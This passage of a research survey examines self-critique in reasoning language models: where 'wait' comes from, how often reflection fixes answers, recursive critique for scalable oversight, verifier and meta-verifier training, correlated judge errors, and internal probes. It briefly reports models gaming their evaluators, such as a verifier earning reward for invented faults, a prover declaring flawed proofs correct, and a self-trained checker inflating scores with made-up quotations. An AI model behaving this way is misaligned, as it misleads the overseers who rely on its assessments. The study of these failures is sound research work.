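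Longer answers also don't necessarily contain more careful reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that GRPO divides each answer's effect on the model by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets four times the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 4,000. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones, and some of the added length could easily look like reflection. A corrected version of GRPO kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer.

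The same paper's main response to the "aha moment" is that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already wrote such remarks. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, the base model interrupted its solution with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again," and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions another report of self-reflection at "epoch 0," the start of training.

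### Where "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through 120 versions of language models, many with a public training history, to find out where models get it. They cite several earlier studies, including one from the company Essential AI, that had found reflective behavior in models before any reinforcement learning.

In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that almost never wrote "wait." Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the 18 cases, the word still appeared less than once in 20,000 tokens after training. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, although the starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. The trained model used "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. Other openings, such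 as "hmm" and "let me check," didn't replace it.

Models usually picked up the word from training data. OLMo-3 used it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its first stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after the next stage, for which its developers had added reasoning traces to the data. Kou and colleagues also found that 13 of 14 models that had started without the word adopted it after learning from reasoning traces.

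Reinforcement learning can make an existing habit much more frequent. In OLMo-3, it raised the word's rate from about 5 to nearly 13 per 1,000 tokens. The result depends on the training recipe. A different version of GRPO, applied to the same starting model, didn't multiply the word's rate, and in another experiment Kou and colleagues' own recipe removed the word from a model that had just learned it. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote such phrases, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified an existing habit in R1-Zero.

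These results show that a model can gain a great deal from reinforcement learning without ever writing "wait." Such a model could still check its work, for example by substituting a solution back into the original equation without expressing any doubt.

### How often reflection changes an answer

Reflection could be useful wherever it comes from. For *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues collected 3,427 answers to math problems from each of eight reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. Another model marked each possible answer in the reasoning traces, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

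More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The method behind these fairly unfavorable results makes checking look less useful than it is. A model whose first answers are mostly right should confirm most of them. And if a model drops a minus sign but catches the mistake before reaching an answer, the correction counts toward the accuracy of its first answer rather than as a benefit of checking.

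Kang and colleagues also used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it wrote a possible answer. It used 30% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points. We can compare that loss with the number of answers that were wrong at the early stop:

| Problem set | Stopped at first answer | Full reasoning | Share of errors removed by continuing (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
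| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| Average | 80.9% | 84.7% | 20% |

Letting the model continue removed about a fifth of the errors, more than one would expect from the figure "fewer than 2% of reflections". Part of this reduction may come from the detector, which could have stopped the model before it had made a real attempt at an answer.

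The table also suggests that reflection corrects a larger share of errors on easier problems. Continuing removed more than half of the errors on MATH-500, the easiest set, but less than a fifth on the three hardest sets. Kang and colleagues found that models reach a first answer sooner on easy problems and then reflect on it more. Much of the rechecking therefore happens on problems with little to fix.

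Two other studies suggest that early mistakes tend to persist. According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models whose first step is wrong usually give a wrong final answer. Hard questions could cause both errors, so this alone doesn't show a failure to check. But the models wrote about as much after a sufficient first step as after a wrong one, which is surprising if they could tell the difference. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), a model answered questions directly and then again with full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, the reasoning often led back to it.

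### Changes of strategy and confidence

A model may also abandon its whole approach partway through a trace. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained small models on math, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o look for such shifts in more than a million traces. It found them in 6.3%. In math, their main model was right 14.4% of the time when it shifted and 32.7% when it didn't. In crosswords, shifts were rarer, but accuracy was higher with them (20.1%) than without them (9.6%).

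A model is more likely to shift its approach when a problem is hard, so these gaps don't measure the effect of shifting. When the researchers adjusted for the problem and the amount of randomness in sampling, the gap in math shrank from about 18 points to 8, and the advantage in crosswords was no longer statistically significant. The shifts may not have caused the remaining 8 points either, since the traces that shifted may already have been going wrong. Shifts didn't become more helpful as training went on.

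If doubt triggered useful checking, shifts should be more common or more successful when the model is unsure. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Higher entropy went with more shifts in crosswords but fewer in math. Among the most uncertain fifth of math traces, those with a shift were right 7.4 percentage points less often than those without one. Among the other four fifths, the gap was 22.9 points. After adjustment, the effect of a shift in the uncertain group wasn't distinguishable from zero.

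The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to reconsider and had it answer again. Accuracy on math rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gain was largest where entropy had been high. The second pass corrected 50,574 answers, about 23% of the wrong ones, and spoiled 23,500, about 23% of the right ones. Although these rates were about equal, accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

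Most of these results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose math accuracy rose only four points during training. The prompts also invited reconsideration, so the shifts weren't entirely spontaneous. The paper gives the rate of shifts for DeepSeek-R1 as no more than 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another, so the comparison with that model is hard to use. The method also relies on explicit cues, so it would miss a model that corrected a line without comment and continued with the same strategy.

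### Why reflection may still matter

Counting corrected answers could miss a benefit that appears during training. Gandhi and colleagues argued in 2025 that habits such as verification and backtracking help a model improve through reinforcement learning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses their framework to track how models change during this training. GPT-4o labels a passage as backtracking if the model being trained identifies an error and explicitly revises its method, and as verification if that model systematically checks intermediate results. These labels are closer to self-critique than a word count is, because they describe what the model does after it expresses a doubt.

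Kang and colleagues found that examples of reflection make good training material. They took reasoning traces that reached the right answer more than six times and cut them off at different points, from the first right answer to the sixth. They trained two models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3.

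Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflection show a model several ways of solving the same problem. The models may also have learned to check their work before giving a first answer, which this analysis can't detect.

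Showing models more successful corrections did not teach them to correct their own mistakes. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces in which a wrong answer became right, from 0% to 100%. At every share, the trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. Kumar and colleagues had also found that imitating corrections was not enough. They got better results by training the model on the mistakes it was currently making and rewarding it for fixing them.

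The strongest evidence that trained checking works still comes from the planted errors, where R1 reached the right answer in nearly nine cases out of ten. Qwen3-8B removed only a fifth of its own errors by continuing. The models and tests differ, but much of the gap is probably because a model's own errors are harder for it to catch than planted ones.

### What a rise in "wait" can show

Kou and colleagues tested words of doubt much as an engineer would test a smoke alarm. They gave a model the start of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or a similar word within the next two sentences. The *hit rate* is how often it did so after an error, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it did so after correct steps. They combined the two into

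d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. When the two rates are equal, d′ is zero. When they are 70% and 10%, it is about 1.8.

Now suppose training raises those rates from 70% and 10% to 90% and 30%. The model says "wait" much more often, but d′ is still about 1.8. It has become readier to express doubt without getting better at telling errors from correct steps. A rise in "wait" is therefore compatible with better, unchanged or worse judgment.

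Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3's use of these words more sensitive to errors, but it also made the model use them more readily. This is some of the best evidence that rewards for final answers can improve a model's checking, though it comes from one training run and from errors that the researchers planted.

A rise in "wait" shows that training has changed how the model writes. It may also give the model more chances to check, since a model that has written "wait" often goes on to look for a mistake. But the count doesn't measure whether the model found one, changed its answer or was right to change it. Kou and colleagues cite one study in which models trained with reinforcement learning lost little accuracy when they were stopped from writing such words. They cite another in which probes detected a change in the model's beliefs where its trace changed direction.

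Asking another language model to judge the traces does not reliably solve the problem. When Kou and colleagues compared such a judge with human labelers, the judge's labels showed the opposite trend in revisions.

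## Criticism of criticism

Kou and colleagues could tell that their language model judge got the direction of a trend wrong only because people had labeled the same traces. A critic's output also needs checking, and where no person is available, another model call can do it. The argument for recursive critique assumes that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. If a reviewer objects that line 14 of a proof divides by zero, a second reviewer only has to examine line 14. But the second reviewer adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

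### People at each level

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the claim first on people and then on models. They gave 32 graduates five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese exams. At the bottom level, a person answers a question and explains why. A first-level critic reads two such answers and decides which option is right. A second-level critic reads the same two answers plus two critiques of them, and again picks an option.

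A second-level verdict therefore takes five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the verdict itself. The same effort could pay for a vote among five independent answers, or among three critiques of one pair of answers. The table compares their accuracy:

| Test | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote over answers, equal effort | Vote over critiques, equal effort |
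|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| High-school math | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Second-level critics were right 12 to 24 points more often than people answering alone, but most of that gain came from the extra work. They scored four points higher than the better of the two votes in math, or two to three questions out of 64, and at most one question higher in each of the other tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a third level on English and math. It scored 67.2% and 93.8%, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes at equal effort, a lead of roughly two questions in each test.

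The critics did more than count earlier verdicts. In math, they were right 90.6% of the time, while adopting the majority view of the answers and critiques would have been right 81.3% of the time. However, the critics also had to answer the original question, so they could have succeeded by using the four worked attempts they were shown to solve it again. The experiment doesn't separate this from skill at judging critiques.

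Wen and colleagues hope that criticism of criticism will let people supervise models that are better than they are at a task. On hard math questions, people working alone scored 43.8% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. People who read two of the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70.3%. When the model added critiques of its critiques, people's score fell to 65.6%. The researchers ran the experiment with two models and two tests, and people did worse with critiques of critiques in three of the four combinations.

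### Models at each level

When models wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques themselves, the critiques at either level mostly failed to improve on the first answers. In one of the better cases, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on competition math rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with a first critique, then to 35.2% and 35.9% at the next two levels. These were questions it sometimes got right, but less than 70% of the time. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 24.7% to 40.0% at the first level and fell to 34.7% at the second.

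Wen and colleagues also sorted the results by what the critic had received from the level below. These are the shares of cases in which Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer:

| The two inputs | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

A program that followed its inputs when they agreed and chose at random when they didn't would produce almost the same table. The upper levels rarely corrected an error that both inputs shared. Gemma recovered from two wrong inputs 13.6% of the time at the first level, but only 2.7% at the third. Some of these questions may have been too hard, and reading two wrong arguments may have swayed the models.

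The levels were more useful in another experiment, where one model criticized its own work at several levels and a larger or smaller model gave the final verdict. The researchers used those verdicts to train a reward model, which then chose among answers to math problems. Extra levels generally helped when the first model was the larger one. When it was the smaller one, the second model did better judging the answers directly, probably because a weak model's self-criticism can mislead a stronger judge.

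Those were ordinary models that the researchers had not trained to judge critiques.

### Checking whether reported faults are real

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model for that job in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their system writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which often have no final answer to check against a known one.

They first trained a verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier read each proof, listed its faults and gave a score. Its reward was

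1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s the mathematicians' score. This left a loophole, because a verifier that gave a bad proof a 0 earned the full reward even if it had invented the fault.

To close this loophole, the mathematicians also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those scores. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The team then continued training the verifier, multiplying its old reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a correct 0 supported by an invented fault could earn no reward.

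The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while its scores for the proofs remained just as accurate. The meta-verifier therefore seems to have made the analyses more truthful without making the scores more accurate. But the meta-verifier also produced the quality figures, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so part of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

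The prover came next. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one answer, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both parts:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its analysis).

The verifier supplies the proof score, and the last factor is a judgment of the prover's analysis of its own proof. If the prover rates a worthless proof as a perfect 1, its reward is 0. If it reports the failure and explains it accurately, its reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The prover therefore gets more reward for assessing a bad proof honestly than for calling it perfect, and much more for finding and repairing the fault before answering.

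As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the team used both levels to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyzed each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reported a fault, the team took a vote of several second-level assessments on whether the fault was real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real fault, it received a 1. The team sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. This procedure replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

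This arrangement makes good use of the asymmetry in difficulty. Repeated searches make the verifier more likely to find a subtle fault, but they also produce more false alarms. The second level only has to sort the real faults from the false ones.

The final model both wrote and checked proofs. With many attempts and up to 16 rounds of revision, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so a single network can contain a strong prover and a useful critic of its proofs. Shao and colleagues don't report how well the prover would have done without the second level of criticism. The prompt also requires a self-evaluation, so the critic is imposed.

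### A judge that trains on its own judgments

The DeepSeek system started from experts' scores at both levels. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses no such scores in its training reward. A judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, reasons about each criterion and marks it YES or NO. A copy of the same model then checks and scores the judge's reasoning, and that score is the judge's only reward. The copy receives the judge's new weights after every training step.

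The first version failed. Over 90 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points. Like the judge, the checker answered YES or NO, in its case to whether the judge had handled each criterion correctly. The two shared weights, so training that made the judge more likely to write YES did the same to the checker, and every YES from the checker counted as reward.

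Liu and colleagues then had the checker give the whole judgment a single score from 0 to 4. With this change, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy rose by 6.3 points. The two levels still shared all their weights, but a general preference for YES no longer increased the reward.

The improvement lasted only for a while. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study:

| Measure | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
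|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Judge's accuracy on all criteria | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Judge's accuracy on medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Checker's score exactly right | 21.5% | 48.2% | 36.0% |

After about step 130 the checker got worse. It began to give mediocre reasoning a 3 or 4, and sometimes made up quotations to justify a high score. The judge learns little when most attempts get similar scores, and nothing inside the loop corrects the checker. The judge's accuracy on hard criteria still kept rising, so anyone who watched only that number would have trained for too long.

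Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point with an index,

V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy on the hard criteria and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of its scale. The checker's error counts double because training compares pairs of scores, and either score can be wrong. By the paper's figures, V was about 0.74 at step 130 and about 0.70 at step 200. Calculating it took 100 examples whose labels people had verified. Human judgment had left the reward but still decided when to stop.

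The decline was milder in the other two models, one of which trained for only 75 steps. It is also unclear whether the model needs to be its own checker. With a checker frozen at its starting weights, accuracy on hard criteria reached only 62.7%, so the checker had to be better than the untrained model. But with a separate checker three times the model's size, accuracy reached 73.1%, almost the same as with self-checking, and results were better on two of three other tests.

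### When the levels share their errors

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and we take the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges all fail on the same cases, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

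Real judges fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation. Ten judges at ρ = 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more helps less and less, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In the three-judge example, suppose the judges give one shared verdict 21% of the time and judge independently otherwise, which also makes the correlation 0.21. The majority would then be right 87.6% of the time.

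Using a different kind of judge may not remove the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with commercial "decision models" and found that the two made correlated errors. Some of these shared errors may reflect unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

To assess self-critique, we need to know how far a model's errors overlap with its critic's. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this with six models and questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how hard each model's errors were to spot. Every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the others', with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of comparable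 errors by other models would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

The models did not know who had written the answers, so the most likely explanation is that the critic missed errors because it lacked the same knowledge as the model that made them. A new session can't supply that knowledge. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can find faulty steps in difficult math solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was likewise worst at finding errors in its own solutions. It also accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, so part of the difference may be that it accepts work like its own more readily.

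These errors only partly overlap. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that reviewers reported. Two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of the defects that either had found, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. A second review by the same model therefore finds new defects, though fewer than a different model would. The comparison covers only reported defects, so it can't show how many both reviewers missed.

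All of these studies examine judges of the same work or critics of a first answer. There is less direct evidence about errors that a critic shares with the critic that reviews it. The best is probably Qwen's 1.6% rate of recovery from two wrong critiques. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that stacking model judges has limited value because they share biases and mostly check consistency rather than truth. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of model evaluators can amplify a shared preference, such as one for fluent over accurate answers, while the evaluators increasingly agree with one another. The late stages of *RecurSE* resemble this, since its checker approved mediocre judgments more and more readily.

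### Recursion that nobody designed

No study appears to have found a model that judges its own criticism unless someone built that step in. Wen and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each level, Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier on experts' scores, and Liu and colleagues programmed the two passes of their loop. These systems also have fewer levels than the word "recursive" suggests. In *RecurSE*, a checker evaluates the judge, and there is no level above the checker.

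Recursion could arise undesigned in a modest form. A reasoning model might doubt a line in its trace, examine the doubt and reject it as mistaken. The words alone wouldn't establish that this was a criticism of a criticism. The model would have to reject false doubts more often than justified ones. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the prover writes passages of this kind, explaining why it first doubted a correct step and why the step is right after all, but the prompt tells it to.

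## Signals of value and correctness inside the network

A network may evaluate its work in its activations without writing anything about it. Researchers look for such evaluations with probes, and have found a good deal of information in the activations about whether an answer is right or likely to turn out right. It is much harder to show that the model uses this information.

### Training and testing a probe

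To train a probe, researchers need many recordings of a model's activations, each labeled by whether the work was right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, got theirs from the traces of six reasoning models, five of which were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then tries another route, so one trace can contain several answers to the same problem. The researchers split each trace where a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" opened a new attempt. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer in each piece and compared it with the known correct answer. The researchers recorded the last layer's activations at the last token of each piece.

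In its simplest form, the probe takes these activations as a list of numbers x and computes

p = σ(w·x + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the language model alone. Zhang and colleagues also tried probes with an extra layer, but in many cases the simple version was good enough. That is informative, because a large probe might work out for itself whether an answer is right, while a weighted sum can only pick up what the network has already computed.

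Researchers test the probe on new problems to measure how well it ranks answers and how well calibrated it is. The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the probe is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives a probability of about 0.8 will be right. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of right answers.

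Most of the probes had an AUC above 0.7. The AUC was 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems. It was above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder AIME competition, although that test contained only 104 answers to 25 problems. Calibration errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

The signal was weaker outside mathematics. A Llama probe trained on grade-school math scored 0.80 on MATH but 0.56 on logic puzzles, and a probe trained on logic puzzles scored 0.67 on new ones. The logic probe ranked math answers fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.81, but its probabilities were off by 17 to 31 points on average. The two subjects therefore seem to share some signal, but a probe whose probabilities are accurate in one subject can give badly wrong probabilities in the other.

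The same method worked much less well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained on long reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that such training strengthens the signal. Their interpretation fits the experiments with planted errors, where models trained on R1's traces recovered far more often than ordinary models.

### Knowing early and carrying on

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on earlier points in each attempt, before the model had stated its answer. The probe's accuracy on MATH peaked at 79% near the end of an attempt and was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. About 77% of the Llama model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so calling every answer right would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best, and more accurate than the probe early on. Raw accuracy understates the probe's performance, because its training adjusted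 for the imbalance between right and wrong answers. The probe's calibration error fell to 0.03 about 60% of the way through an attempt, so its probabilities were informative well before the answer appeared.

The researchers then used the probe to decide when the Llama model should stop. Whenever the model reached an answer, the software checked the probe's score and, if it passed a threshold, cut off the trace and submitted that answer. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when it ran to the end. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a similar number of tokens.

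Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is right but don't use the information efficiently. The models went on checking even when their activations contained good evidence that they had finished.

Problem difficulty may explain part of this. A probe that recognized only which problems are easy for the model would still give high scores to mostly right answers. It would also save tokens, since it would stop the model early on easy problems and let it continue on hard ones. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would separate recognizing easy problems from recognizing correct answers. The distinction matters a lot for self-critique, because knowing that a problem is hard isn't enough for a model to identify which of its lines to fix.

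### Reading the whole answer

A probe on a single token misses whatever the network computed along the way. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a larger reader with about 5 million parameters, built at the University of Alberta. It takes in the last layer's activations for the whole question and answer, plus the model's attention maps, which record how much each token drew on each earlier one. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size, so a long answer takes no more work to assess than a short one, and outputs a probability that the answer is right. The training labels came from checking the model's answers to math and trivia questions against the known answers. For the largest model, the whole process cost about $25.

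On the math answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gnosis had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for a final-token probe of the kind Zhang and colleagues used. On trivia, the figures were 0.87 and 0.71. Gnosis also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model acting as a judge, in most comparisons. The exceptions include the math answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, where Gemini scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85. Gnosis came close to its best performance after the first 40% of an answer, although it was trained only on complete answers.

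Ghasemabadi and Niu call Gnosis a "self-awareness mechanism", which is misleading because Gnosis monitors a frozen language model from outside, and the model never receives the score. A version of Gnosis trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored math answers from a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model itself. This suggests that much of what Gnosis detects doesn't depend on the particular network that wrote the answer. It may be detecting signs of error that models in one family share, and it transferred best between models that write in a similar style.

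### A probe in place of PPO's critic

In May 2026, Choi and colleagues introduced POISE, a training method that uses a linear probe in place of PPO's critic. The probe receives the average activations from the end of the question and from the end of the reasoning, along with measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. It predicts the chance of success on the question, and the training program subtracts this prediction from the reward to get the answer's advantage.

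This arrangement works only if the probe does not score the same answer it reads. A probe that could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly might predict 0.95 for a right answer and 0.05 for a wrong one. The actual rewards would then differ from the predictions by only +0.05 and −0.05, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. Choi and colleagues therefore have the model answer each question twice and use the activations from each answer to set the expected score for the other. When the probe instead set the expected score for the same answer it had read, the trained model averaged 40.7% on seven math tests, compared with 50.1% for the full method.

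The probe therefore predicts success on the prompt well, but it does not verify the reasoning. PPO, using a separate critic as large as the actor, scored 49.3% on the same math tests. On a broader set of 17 benchmarks, POISE averaged 58.1% with one model and 49.9% with a second. Another method also used two answers per question, but for each answer it took the other's actual score as the expected score. It averaged 56.4% and 48.3% with the same two models.

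POISE is good evidence for one part of the theoretical argument, that a trained actor contains the kind of information a critic would supply. The probe's prediction stayed accurate throughout training because the training program kept refitting the probe as the actor changed. But the training program, not the actor, uses the prediction.

### A readable signal and a used one

Every result so far faces the same objection, that the model may not use a signal that an outsider can decode. Suppose a model's wrong solutions tend to be long. The network already has to track its position in the text for tasks such as closing brackets and ending paragraphs. A probe trained to predict errors would pick up this information and do fairly well, even if nothing in the network treated a long solution as a bad one.

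Practical benefits partly support the objection rather than answer it. Zhang and colleagues saved a quarter of the tokens by reading the model's activations, but only because the model had not made full use of the same information. The model may still use that information in part, or for some purpose other than deciding when to stop.

Changing a signal inside the network can show whether the model relies on it, but only if the model's behavior then changes in the expected way. If researchers remove a signal that represents "this is going badly", a model that relied on it should stop going back over bad work. If the model instead loses the ability to write sentences, the researchers have removed something else, or much more than the signal.

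### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

Xu and colleagues tried to locate a critic inside a language model. They looked for individual neurons, by which they mean single coordinates of the residual stream, that carry information about value or temporal-difference errors.

For value, they trained a two-layer probe on one layer of the network at a time. Training minimized the sum of the squared temporal-difference errors over an answer, which pushes the probe's estimate at each token toward its estimate at the next one, and the last estimate toward the actual result. They then ranked the probe's inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of its inputs. The neurons behind the remaining inputs are the *value neurons*.

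Xu and colleagues trained the probe this way because a probe that learned only from final results might rely on fixed features of the question. But in their main test, they read the value before the model has written anything, when only the question can be evaluated. Across four models and two tests, the average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.52 for the models' own stated confidence and 0.62 for the length of the question, which can be measured without looking inside the network. The comparison also somewhat favors the value neurons, since their figure comes from the best level of pruning. At the end of a finished answer, on a different math test, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, which is better evidence of a signal about the work itself.

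*Dopamine neurons* are named after brain cells that respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. To find these neurons in a language model, Xu and colleagues split solutions into paragraphs and measured each paragraph's temporal-difference error by having the model finish the solution several times from each break. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors from the activations and pruned it as before. In one example, a fifth-layer neuron's activation peaked when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail. In another, the same neuron's activation dipped where the model made a logical error.

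A signal like this would be more useful to a critic than an estimate for the whole question, because it points to a particular step. But it was weak on average. The rank correlation between predicted and measured errors was 0.28 across the layers of one model for paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. When the researchers included changes as small as 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15.

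They also used the signal to guide a search. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, and the software kept the one with the highest predicted temporal-difference error. Averaged over three models, accuracy on competition math was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the software chose at random and 67.3% when it asked the model how likely each continuation was to be right. The activations therefore contained information about the quality of a step that the model had not fully used when choosing what to write, although the software acted as the critic, as it did with early stopping.

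### Switching off the value neurons

Xu and colleagues then set the value neurons to zero and measured how well the model could still do math. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained with reinforcement learning, solved 75.2% of 500 competition problems when intact. In each trial they switched off 1% of the neurons in one layer. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen in four other ways: at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token instead of success, by the size of their weights, and by Wanda, a standard method for deciding which parts of a network matter.

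| Layer | Value neurons off | Random neurons off | Next-token neurons off | Largest weights off | Wanda's choice off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

The model's accuracy depends on the value neurons, which a probe alone can't show. In further trials on the second layer, switching off four kinds of neuron or weight that earlier research had found unusually important lowered accuracy by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

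It doesn't follow that they matter *because* they carry value. A network that lost only its critic should still make its usual first attempts but fail to catch some of the bad ones. When Kang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B off at its first answer, removing all later checking, its accuracy on the same 500 problems fell by three points. Evaluation before the first answer might well contribute more than that, but a fall from 75.2% to 1.2% looks like the loss of the actor, the part of the network that produces the attempts.

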